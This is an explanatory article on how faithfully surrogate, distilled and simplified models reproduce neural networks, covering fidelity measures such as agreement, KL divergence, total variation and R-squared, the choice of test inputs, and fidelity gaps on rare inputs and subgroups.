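# How Faithfully Simplified and Distilled Models Reproduce Neural Networks

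## What is a surrogate of a neural network, and what is fidelity?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and computes another list, such as a probability for each kind of object the photograph might show. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can run it and inspect every weight, but a person can't follow a description made of millions of weights. A common response is to study a simpler model, called a surrogate, in place of the network. The network it stands in for is called the original network.

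The practice has spread beyond research. *Annexe 3* of the UK data regulator ICO's guidance describes surrogates built from an opaque system's predictions as "an understandable proxy of the complex model". In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Páez argues that very simple surrogates can give lay people some grasp of an automated system that affects them. These uses depend on the surrogate's fidelity, which is how closely its behaviour matches the original network's.

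### Distillation

One model can substitute for another because models with quite different internals can compute the same function, or nearly the same one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that people tend to equate a network's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a model with a different form could have the same knowledge. They proposed treating the knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. Distillation trains a second model to approximate this mapping using the first model's outputs. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and a neural network trained on them is the student.

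The outputs contain more than a top answer. Given a picture of a BMW, a good classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises. They are usually too small to have much effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarge them first. A classifier computes a raw score z<sub>i</sub> for each class i and converts the scores into probabilities q<sub>i</sub>:

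$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

T is the temperature, normally 1. For example, three classes with scores of 9, 4 and 1 have probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0003 at T = 1. At T = 5 the probabilities are about 0.64, 0.23 and 0.13. The order is the same, but the difference between the two wrong classes is now large enough for a student to learn from. The student is trained at the raised temperature and then used at T = 1.

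Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the 10,000 test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened outputs, it made 74.

That experiment served the first purpose of distillation, which is to produce models that need less computation to run. The second purpose is to help people understand a network by training a more readable model on its outputs. A company that only needs a small digit reader can be content with 74 errors, but someone who wants to understand the large network has to check whether the student makes the same errors. The error totals can't settle this, because they are consistent with the two networks disagreeing on as few as 7 images or as many as 141.

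Hinton and colleagues advise adding a small reward for the correct label when distilling a network, because a small student cannot match its teacher exactly and erring towards the truth makes it more accurate. But if the student is meant to show what the teacher does, the same reward can make it less faithful by pulling it away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong.

### Kinds of surrogate

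The oldest kind of surrogate is a readable model trained on the network's outputs. The builder collects inputs, runs the network on them, and fits the readable model to the outputs, ignoring the true answers. This requires the ability to run the network but no access to its weights. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that the literature recognises only a few model types as readable: decision trees, rules and linear models. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the input's features that ends in an answer. Rules are if-then statements, and any tree can be converted into a set of them. A linear model multiplies each feature by a constant and adds up the results; an additive model is a looser version in which each feature contributes along its own curve. Páez points out that readability has limits. Trees can grow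 too large for anyone to understand, and the builder of a linear model may leave out a feature that matters only in combination with another.

A student network, whether smaller than its teacher or the same size, can also serve as a surrogate. It can represent functions that a short tree cannot. A small student has fewer parts to examine than its teacher, but it is not much easier to read. Páez cites a case in which researchers compressed a deep network into a shallow one and got another black box.

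The remaining kind of surrogate is the original network with some of its internals simplified. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) simplified the vectors that one part of a language model computes, then ran the altered model. It either reduced the vectors to a few dimensions or grouped them into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built a "replacement model" by swapping certain layers of a language model for transcoders, which are wide layers with few units active at a time, trained to reproduce the outputs of the layers they replace. Because these surrogates keep much of the original network, researchers hope to learn from them how the network arrives at an output as well as which output it gives.

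A global surrogate should match the original network across all inputs, while a local surrogate should match it only near a single input. According to Páez, local methods explain decisions and global methods explain what the model is capable of. He favours global methods, partly because local explanations can change drastically when the input barely changes.

A local surrogate gains fidelity by covering fewer inputs. Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt and add back the transcoders' errors on that prompt, so that its outputs match the original model's exactly. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which fits a curve closely near a chosen point and less well farther away.

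### From rule extraction to simplified internals

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates rule extraction to the end of the 1980s, when the computer scientist Stephen Gallant built expert systems around neural networks and needed a way to explain their inferences. He wrote a routine that extracted logical rules from a simple network. Others followed in the 1990s, including Thrun. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, he saw compact sets of if-then rules as a remedy for networks that people could not understand.

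By the middle of that decade there were enough methods to need sorting. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation. They separated "pedagogical" methods, which treat the network as opaque and learn from its outputs, from "decompositional" ones, which extract rules from individual units and then combine them. They also set out four criteria for judging the extracted rules:

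- Fidelity: how well the rules mimic the network.
- Accuracy: how well the rules classify new examples.
- Consistency: whether rules from different training sessions classify examples in the same way.
- Comprehensibility: how many rules there are, and how many conditions each contains.

A separate line of work aimed to make models run where storage or computing power was short, such as in hearing aids. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles, which are groups of models that produce a joint prediction, into single small models. Nine years later, Hinton and colleagues generalised this method, called model compression. They showed that distillation at very high temperatures becomes equivalent to model compression's training method, which matches the raw scores directly.

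Current work on simplified internals comes from interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, but it also has roots in rule extraction. Friedman and colleagues note that their clustering method has precedents in 1990s work on extracting rules from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Two of the 1995 criteria, accuracy and fidelity, are easy to confuse. Accuracy compares a model's answers with the true answers, while fidelity compares a surrogate's answers with the original network's, whether or not those are right. The simplest measure of fidelity is agreement, the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same top answer.

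Suppose a bank's network approves or refuses loans, and it is wrong about 40 of 100 past applicants. A surrogate that repeats all 100 decisions has 100% agreement with the network and 60% accuracy. Another surrogate that is right about every applicant has 100% accuracy but only 60% agreement. The bank would make better loans with the second surrogate, but it is a poor guide to the network because it fails to reproduce the network's 40 mistakes.

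Real surrogates fall between these extremes. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik trained decision trees to imitate networks and reported both accuracy and fidelity. On heart-disease data, the tree was 81.8% accurate and agreed with its network on 94.1% of test cases. On promoters, stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, the tree was more accurate (87.6%) but less faithful (85.7%).

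Those two trees differ more than they appear to. Each task has two classes, so whenever a tree and its network disagree, exactly one of them is right. We can therefore use the networks' accuracies, 84.5% for heart disease and 90.6% for promoters, to calculate how many of its network's errors each tree repeats. The heart disease tree repeats about nine in ten. The promoter tree repeats only about four in ten, so anyone who studied it to find out where its network fails would miss most of the failures.

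Zhou argued that fidelity and accuracy conflict in principle, because wherever the network is wrong, a surrogate cannot both match it and be correct. He separated two goals that researchers had confused: replacing the network with a readable model, for which accuracy matters and fidelity does not, and understanding the network, for which fidelity matters. For the second goal, a surrogate that outperforms the network is a bad sign. Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, revived the argument for newer systems and saw no coherent compromise between the two goals.

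The conflict between accuracy and fidelity matters more when the network errs more often. A perfectly accurate surrogate of a network that is right 99% of the time will agree with it 99% of the time. With a good network and ordinary test data, the two measures can therefore be hard to tell apart, and a surrogate that has only learned the task will look faithful. The two measures differ on the kinds of inputs that the network often gets wrong.

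### Global behaviour

A surrogate is useful for predicting what a network would do with inputs that nobody has tried, many of which are unusual. Someone who already has the network and a particular input can run the network on it. *Chapter 8 Global Model-Agnostic Methods*, a textbook chapter, uses "global" for methods that describe a model's average behaviour. Prediction needs a broader definition, so here a network's global behaviour means what it does over its whole range of possible inputs, including rare, unfamiliar and altered ones.

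A surrogate can score high on fidelity and still disagree with the network on rare inputs or small subgroups. If one loan applicant in 10,000 has no credit history and a large inheritance, a test set of 1,000 will probably contain nobody like that, and the surrogate's score will be the same whether or not it matches the network on such people. The score can also hide disagreement on a subgroup that the test set does include. If 200 of 10,000 applicants come from one district, and the surrogate disagrees with the network on half of them and on no one else, agreement is still 99%, but the surrogate is useless to an official checking whether the network discriminates against that district.

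Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ from it systematically, as applications made in a recession differ from those made in a boom. Friedman and colleagues want people to understand a model well enough to anticipate failures and unsafe behaviour in new situations, and they give two reasons to doubt that simplified models make this possible. Some simplifications are calculated from a particular sample of inputs and so depend on it. Others do not, but may still look faithful on in-distribution inputs and fail on out-of-distribution ones. In experiments with small language models, the researchers repeatedly found such drops in fidelity, or fidelity gaps.

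A surrogate can sometimes still match its network on unfamiliar inputs, though. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images used to train an MNIST student. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly, and 996 after they adjusted a single constant to suit the test set. The teacher made so few errors that the student's accuracy here is roughly its rate of agreement with the teacher. The teacher's softened outputs for other digits evidently contained a good deal of information about 3s. But nobody could have predicted this result from the student's score on the other nine digits.

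Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. For example, extra income might raise an applicant's chances only if existing debts are low. An additive surrogate cannot represent this interaction, but it can still score well if most applicants have similar debts.

An intervention is a deliberate change to a network's input or its internal components. For example, a refused applicant may want to know whether earning a tenth more would have reversed the decision. A surrogate that matches the network on the original application can still be wrong about the altered one. Researchers also intervene inside networks by strengthening or suppressing a component and observing what follows. Ameisen and colleagues do this because their local replacement model may work by different mechanisms from the original network, even though its outputs match exactly. The responses they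 measured were mostly qualitatively consistent with the surrogate's account, with some deviations.

When a system acts repeatedly, each action affects what it encounters next, so measuring fidelity requires deciding which inputs to use. Bewley describes decision trees trained to imitate car-driving policies. The largest trees matched the policies on more than 99.9% of unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A tree's small departures from the original policy can lead the car into situations that the original never encountered and the test data don't cover. Fidelity could be computed over the situations the original encounters, those the surrogate encounters, or those selected for their importance, and Bewley expects the three scores to differ for the same surrogate.

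## How is fidelity measured?

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists 34 works that compare a surrogate's outputs with the original model's, using measures such as accuracy and correlation. Two surrogates can rank differently depending on the measure, and a surrogate's score on any one measure can vary with the inputs it is tested on.

### Agreement

For a classifier, the usual measure is agreement. Write f for the original network, g for the surrogate and x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub> for the test inputs:

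$$\text{Agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\text{top}(g(x_i)) = \text{top}(f(x_i))\,\right]$$

Here "top" picks the class with the highest probability, and the bold 1 equals one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. Agreement works even for a decision tree that outputs only a class. But it ignores everything except the top class, so a network that gives a 51% probability to refusing a loan counts the same as one that gives 99%. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know how close an applicant came to a different decision.

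Research on compressed language models often uses a cruder version of agreement. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) counts "flips", which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. Unlike agreement, this count requires true labels and misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

### KL divergence

When both models output probabilities, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares all of them. If the network gives class j the probability p<sub>j</sub> and the surrogate gives it q<sub>j</sub>, then for one input

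$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the network's and the surrogate's predicted class distributions is zero when they match, and it grows as the surrogate gives too little probability to classes to which the network assigns high probability. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The fidelity score is the average divergence over the test inputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) report it alongside agreement in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* because it is sensitive to the probabilities of every class.

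The two measures can conflict. Suppose the network gives one loan applicant probabilities of 0.6 for approval and 0.4 for refusal, while the surrogate gives 0.9 and 0.1. Both models give approval the higher probability, so they agree, but the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 nats. For a second applicant, the network gives 0.51 and 0.49, and the surrogate gives 0.49 and 0.51. They disagree, but the divergence is only about 0.0008 nats.

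| | Network (0.6, 0.4), surrogate (0.9, 0.1) | Network (0.51, 0.49), surrogate (0.49, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Same top answer? | Yes | No |
| KL divergence | 0.31 nats | 0.0008 nats |
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.02 |

The KL divergence is nearly 400 times larger for the first applicant, where the surrogate's decision matches the network's, than for the second, where it doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use this kind of near-tie to argue that a measure of similarity should take probabilities into account. They are right if the goal is to reproduce the probabilities the network assigns, but if the goal is to predict who gets the loan, the surrogate is wrong only about the second applicant.

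KL divergence depends on direction, so swapping the network and the surrogate changes the first applicant's value from 0.31 nats to 0.23. It is also infinite whenever the surrogate gives zero probability to a class to which the network gives any probability, which makes it useless for a tree that outputs only yes or no. A few inputs can also dominate the average.

This last quirk causes problems in practice. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models with their originals, checking at each token (a word or piece of a word) whether the top choice had changed. For a given model and body of text, KL divergence predicted disagreement well. Disagreement rose roughly with the square root of KL divergence, and nine unrelated kinds of perturbation followed nearly the same curve. Comparisons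 across models and texts were less reliable. Among pairs of compression methods whose disagreement rates differed by at least 10%, the method with the lower KL divergence changed the top choice more often in 11% of cases.

Averaging explains most of this. Two copies can both average 0.01 nats of divergence per token when one diverges by 0.01 nats at every token and the other diverges by 1 nat at one token in 100 and matches exactly at the rest. If the chance of a changed decision at each token is proportional to the square root of its divergence, the first copy changes ten times as many decisions as the second.

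Felicio recommends total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |p_j - q_j|$$

Total variation ranked the wrong method higher in only 1% of the same comparisons. It was also close to the disagreement rate, with a median of 1.05 changed decisions per unit of total variation. On computer code, however, this ratio fell below one for two models. Total variation can still conflict with agreement on a single input, as the table shows.

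### R-squared

A network that estimates a house price has no top answer to compare. For numerical outputs the common choice is R-squared:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i) - g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i) - \bar{f})^2}$$

where f̄ is the network's average output over the test inputs. A perfect copy scores 1. A surrogate that always answers with the network's average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The measure also suits local surrogates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses it to score improved versions of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around a single input, on randomly altered copies of that input.

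R-squared does not show how large a surrogate's errors are, because it measures them relative to the spread of the network's outputs. A surrogate that typically misses the network's house-price estimates by £20,000 has an R-squared of 0.99 across a country where those estimates have a standard deviation of £200,000. With the same errors in a suburb where the standard deviation is £25,000, its R-squared is 0.36.

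A surrogate with a high R-squared can also miss much of what makes the network useful, because that may depend on the last few per cent of variance in the network's outputs. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers and found that some with high R-squared lacked the network's predictive advantage over simpler models. Several predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

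### Error probability

Theoretical work usually states fidelity as the probability of an error:

$$\text{err}_\mu(g) = \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\left[\,g(x) \neq f(x)\,\right]$$

For a classifier, g(x) and f(x) here are the top answers, and μ is a distribution of inputs, which specifies how often each kind of input comes up. An error is an input on which g(x) and f(x) differ. The rate of agreement on a random sample from μ estimates one minus the probability of an error. For numerical outputs, an error can mean a difference larger than some tolerance, such as £10,000.

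Like agreement, error probability counts a near-tie and a confident contradiction as equal errors. Its advantage is that its formula includes μ, so computing it requires first deciding which inputs count. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, also requires this decision for a measure that compares probabilities, the average squared difference between surrogate and network. Burger separates the inputs used to fit a surrogate from those used to evaluate it, since the two may come from different distributions.

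### Which inputs?

The other measures depend on μ just as much, although their formulas show only a list of test inputs. If the possible inputs divide into regions A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>K</sub>, the overall error is a weighted average of the errors in each region:

$$\text{err}_\mu(g) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu(A_k)\,\text{err}_{\mu}(g \mid A_k)$$

The surrogate and the network fix the error at each input, and the choice of μ fixes the weights.

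Burger shows how much the weights can matter. He trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then picked 50 points where it gave the two classes nearly equal probability. Around each, he scattered thousands of random points, fitted a simple surrogate to some and tested it on others. The average squared difference between the network's and surrogate's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.109 close to the point being explained, where only 4.3% of the test points fell. A skill score, which has the same form as R-squared and compares the surrogate with a constant guess, was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near the point.

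Test inputs usually come from one of four sources. The training data are the most convenient but the least informative, because the surrogate may have been fitted to them and the network behaves unusually on them. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained networks on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. One network classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, but only 60.5% of new ones. A surrogate built without any information about this network that always gave the correct labels would therefore agree with it on 99.98% of the training images but only 60.5% of the new ones.

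Held-out data come from the same source as the training data, but neither the network nor the surrogate has trained on them. They are the right choice for estimating how often the surrogate matches the network in ordinary use, but not how often it does so on rare inputs.

Synthetic queries are inputs that the tester makes up. Their supply is unlimited because the network can label any input. With two features, a tester can cover the whole range with a fine grid. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) does this for an illustration. With 20 features and ten values for each, the grid would have 10<sup>20</sup> points, so testers sample at random instead, and random samples can be unrealistic. When Burger added random noise to five features of US census records, about 73% of the results were physically impossible, mostly because they had negative capital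 gains or losses. Most people have neither gains nor losses, and noise makes each of these zeros negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, but resampling from similar real records produced no impossible cases.

Unrealistic queries can also make the surrogate itself less accurate. In another of Burger's experiments, on a model made of many decision trees, some surrogates were fitted to LIME's own synthetic inputs and others to resampled inputs. On nearby real records, those fitted to LIME's inputs had 2.7 times the squared error of the others. The two sets of inputs differed in several ways, so lack of realism may not explain all of the extra error. Some tests also require unrealistic inputs, such as a test of how a network handles corrupted data.

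Fidelity can be measured on shifted, or out-of-distribution, data. *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) calculates agreement on the original test sentences and on altered versions of them. The fidelity gap for an alteration is the first figure minus the second. This gap may differ considerably between alterations, so a surrogate's "out-of-distribution fidelity" means little unless the distribution is specified.

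### Agreement that comes from accuracy

Even with a sensible measure and suitable inputs, a surrogate may score well for reasons that have little to do with learning from the network. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models that are right on 55%, 75% and 95% of test inputs. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, which happens if both are right on the 55% that the first gets right and both make the same mistakes on the 5% that the third gets wrong. The second and third must agree on at least 70%, because their errors cover at most 30% of inputs and both are right on the rest. The 75% model therefore looks like a better copy of the 95% model than the 55% model does, though neither was trained to copy it.

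Two models with accuracies a and b agree on at least a fraction a + b − 1 of inputs and at most 1 − |a − b|. The minimum rises with accuracy, so two models that are both 98% accurate must agree on at least 96% of inputs.

One response is to subtract the matches that accuracy would produce by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, count a match when two models are both right or both wrong. If the errors were independent, the expected share of matches would be

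$$c_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

and with an observed share c<sub>obs</sub>, their corrected score is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For accuracies of 95% and 75%, the expected share of matches is 72.5%. If the models match on 78%, κ is 0.055/0.275, or 0.2. The highest possible κ for this pair is only 0.27, because models with unequal accuracies can't match everywhere, so 0.2 is better than it sounds. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) warns about this limit and adds that κ is undefined when both models are perfect. κ also counts two different wrong answers as a match, which Goel and colleagues fix with a version that uses the models' probabilities.

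A more basic difficulty is that separately trained networks don't make independent errors, since some photographs are hard for all of them. Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers with different designs made the same errors far more often than chance would predict, and more consistently than people did with one another. A surrogate could therefore have a high κ without having learned anything from the particular network it is meant to imitate.

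Stanton and colleagues deal with this by measuring how much two unrelated networks have in common, instead of assuming it:

1. Train a teacher, A, and distil a student from it.
2. Train a second teacher, B, on the same task but independently of A, and distil a second student from B by exactly the same procedure.
3. Run both students and teacher A on the same test inputs, and measure how often each student agrees with A.
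4. Credit distillation only with the difference.

Suppose a student distilled from network A agrees with A on 85% of test images, and a student distilled from an unrelated network B agrees with A on 81%. Learning from A then accounts for 4 percentage points of the first student's agreement. Stanton and colleagues report that a student of an unrelated network often came nearly as close to the teacher as the teacher's own student did.

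Mason-Williams and colleagues ran a similar comparison across images, sound and text. Their control was an independently trained network, not another teacher's student, and it began from the same random weights as the teacher but saw the training data in a different order. These are the results for one teacher on each of three tasks, with students of the same design as the teacher:

| Task | Student's agreement with teacher | Control's agreement with teacher | Difference (points) |
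|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 84.9% | 84.7% | 0.2 |
| TinyImageNet, with randomly altered training images | 86.4% | 80.4% | 6.0 |
| Spoken commands | 88.6% | 85.6% | 3.0 |

The first two students have similar agreement, but the difference is 30 times as large for the second, which a reader could not tell from the first column alone.

The student's measured advantage also depends on the choice of control. For the spoken commands, Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks by distillation but replaced the teacher's outputs with equal probabilities for every class, which contain no information about the teacher. The best of these networks agreed with the teacher 87.5% of the time, which cuts the student's advantage from 3.0 points to 1.1. These networks were also more accurate than the first control, which probably explains some of their extra agreement. Using a control that is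 less accurate than the student makes the student's advantage look larger than it should.

The raw score is still accurate when it is close to the control score. A student that agrees with its teacher on 84.9% of new images will predict the teacher's answers at that rate, wherever the agreement comes from. But when the two scores are close, the agreement mostly reflects knowledge of the task and of how networks in general handle it. An auditor who wants to know what is peculiar to one network should look at the difference between the scores. Researchers can use the same control for a decision tree by fitting a second tree to an independent network and scoring it against the original network.

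### Complexity and coverage

Making a surrogate larger can nearly always increase its fidelity. A tree with a branch for every training case would match the network on all of them without explaining how it works. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that a surrogate should be as simple as possible because it represents the calculation a person has to do in their head. A complicated surrogate would itself need to be interpreted.

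A fidelity score needs to be accompanied by a measure of the surrogate's size. Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers mostly use simple counts, such as the depth of a tree, the number of rules or the number of terms. These counts are rough proxies for readability, and they are useful for comparing surrogates of the same kind. There is no known way to convert between them, for example between the leaves of a tree and the terms of a linear model.

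Suppose three trees imitate the same network. One has 7 leaves and 92% agreement, another has 40 leaves and 95%, and the last has 45 leaves and 94%. The 45-leaf tree is out, since the 40-leaf tree is both smaller and more faithful. Neither of the other two beats the other on both counts. Surrogates that no rival beats in this way form the Pareto frontier, and a choice among them depends on how much complexity the reader will put up with. A builder can make the trade explicit by minimising

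$$\text{err}_\mu(g) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(g)$$

where λ is the price of each extra leaf. At a price of 0.001, the 7-leaf tree wins, with 0.087 against 0.090. At half that price the 40-leaf tree wins, with 0.070 against 0.0835.

Poyiadzi and colleagues add a third quantity, coverage, meaning how much of the input space the surrogate is supposed to describe. In their toy example, a tree with 7 leaves matches a classifier on 92% of points across the whole range. On a smaller region, a tree of that size can do at least as well, or a smaller tree can reach the same 92%. But a surrogate that is simple and perfectly faithful over a tiny region isn't much use. They suggest holding one quantity fixed and studying the others. For example, one could fix the region and look for the most faithful linear model with at most five terms.

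Surrogates can be compared by fidelity when they are scored on the same region and have the same size. A local surrogate with 98% agreement and a global tree with 90% are scored on different regions, so the 8-point difference doesn't show which method is better.

Coverage affects the content of an explanation as well as its fidelity score. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted simple two-feature surrogates to a neural network within smaller and smaller circles around one input. In the widest circle, the first feature had a positive coefficient, so raising that feature appeared to push the network towards one class. In the narrower circles, where the surrogate was more faithful, the coefficient was negative.

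## What can a high average score hide?

The loan examples showed that a high fidelity score can hide disagreements on rare inputs and in small subgroups. It can also hide a surrogate's failure to reproduce the small part of the network's behaviour that makes the network better than a simpler model.

### Rare behaviour

Suppose a surrogate matches its network on all n test inputs. Its true rate of disagreement, over the distribution that supplied those inputs, could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the inputs are independent draws, the chance of n matches in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To claim that the rate is below some limit e, the tester has to rule out every rate of e or more. The hardest of these to rule out is e itself, which produces n matches with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. The tester can make the claim with confidence 1 − d once this probability is no more than d:

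$$(1-e)^n \le d \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/d)}{-\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/d)}{e}$$

The approximation works because −ln(1 − e) is very close to e when e is small. At 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is about 3, so the tester needs about 3/e inputs.

| Rate of disagreement | Inputs needed to rule it out with 95% confidence | Chance that a test of 1,000 inputs misses it |
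|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 99.9% |

A test of 1,000 inputs usually catches common disagreements but will probably miss one that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If the network handles a million inputs a day, such a disagreement comes up about 100 times a day.

The 95% describes the test rather than the surrogate, and means that a surrogate with a disagreement rate of 1 in 10,000 or more would pass at most one time in 20. The guarantee holds only if the builder settles on the surrogate before seeing the test inputs. If a builder tries 20 surrogates and keeps one that passes, there are 20 chances for a bad surrogate to pass by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the tester has to replace d with d/20, which doubles the number of inputs required to about 60,000.

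Few surrogates pass such a test. A single mismatch raises the number of inputs required from 30,000 to about 47,000, and the decision trees described earlier disagreed with their networks on 6% and 14% of test cases. For surrogates like these, it is more useful to test how well they match the network on a particular rare kind of input, such as loan applicants with no credit history and a large inheritance. By the same formula, 300 matches in a row on such applicants would put an upper bound of 1% on the disagreement rate among them. If they make up 1 in 10,000 of all applicants, a tester who samples at random needs about three million applicants to find 300 of them. Looking them up or inventing realistic examples reduces the number needed to 300, but the tester has to know in advance which kind of input to look for.

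### Subgroups

Suppose a surrogate agrees with its network on 98% of all inputs, and on 99% of those from a majority that makes up 95% of the population. Agreement for the remaining 5%, x, then has to satisfy

$$0.98 = 0.95 \times 0.99 + 0.05x$$

which gives x = 0.79. The surrogate is wrong about one in five members of the minority. They supply a twentieth of the inputs and more than half of the disagreements.

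Suppose an auditor uses the surrogate to look for discrimination, and the network approves loans for 60% of the majority and 39% of the minority. A surrogate with the agreement rates above could approve 60% of both groups, if every minority applicant it disagreed about were someone the network refuses. The auditor would then see none of the 21-point difference, even though the surrogate matches 98% of the network's decisions.

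The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, make this exact. Let gap(f) be the network's average output for one group minus its average output for the other, and gap(g) the same quantity for the surrogate. Then

$$\text{gap}(g) - \text{gap}(f) = \overline{(g-f)}_{\text{group 1}} - \overline{(g-f)}_{\text{group 2}}$$

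where the bars denote averages of the surrogate's signed errors. If the surrogate in the example had wrongly approved and wrongly refused equal numbers of the minority, it would have reported the network's approval rate for them correctly. But it would still have been wrong about one in five of them, which is what matters to an applicant who wants to know the reason for a refusal.

Balagopalan and colleagues went on to measure fidelity by group on four sets of real records. They used half of each set to train a neural network and a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs probabilities), and most of the rest to train surrogates of both. They kept a tenth for the final test. The surrogates were LIME, an additive model, a small decision tree and SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from the individual features. They had no direct access to group membership. The table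 gives the average difference in agreement between groups, in percentage points, for surrogates of the neural networks:

| Records | Network predicts | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | Income over $50,000 | Sex | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Law students | Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Intensive-care patients | Death in the unit | Sex | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
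| Criminal defendants | Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The paper's summary reports gaps of up to 7% between groups, but several of its results show larger ones. For the law students, LIME's agreement with the network was 21.4 points lower for the worst-served racial group than for students as a whole. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its contributions are then guaranteed to add up to the network's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer features, as people often do to shorten explanations.

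The worst-served group can be the majority. When there are two groups, the worse-served group's shortfall from the average is the gap between the groups times the better-served group's share of the population. On the census data, LIME's shortfall was 6.9 points and its gap was 20.6, so the better-served group made up about a third of the people. Women make up a third of those records, so LIME was less faithful for men. One likely reason is that few of the women earned over $50,000, so a surrogate that always predicted a low income would match the network on most of them.

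The choice of measure can also change how unequal a surrogate looks. LIME's average signed error on the census data differed by only 0.8 points between the sexes, so it nearly preserved the network's average difference between men and women despite the 20.6-point gap in agreement. For a tree that imitated the logistic regression on the intensive-care data, agreement differed by only 1.2 points between the sexes, but AUROC differed by 8.1 points. AUROC here is the chance that the tree assigns a higher risk to a random patient whom the logistic regression expects to die than to a random patient whom it expects to live. Few patients died, so a tree could agree with the logistic regression about most of them by predicting survival, even if it ranked the patients at risk poorly.

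Small groups also make the gaps hard to measure. A group that makes up 5% of a 1,000-person test set has 50 members, and an agreement rate of 79% among 50 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combinations such as sex within race because the samples would have been too small.

### Can training close the gaps?

Gaps may arise because surrogates are trained on too few examples from some groups, but rebalancing the data had mixed results. Balagopalan and colleagues repeated examples from the smaller groups until each group was equally represented, then retrained the decision trees. This helped little on most of the data. It looked promising for the network trained on intensive-care records but made the gap considerably larger for the logistic regression trained on the same records.

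For LIME, they tried Just Train Twice, which fits a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and fits a second model that gives those examples more weight. It narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets when the original model was a neural network. Only the improvement on the census data was statistically significant, at a lenient threshold of 10%, and it still left a gap of one to two points.

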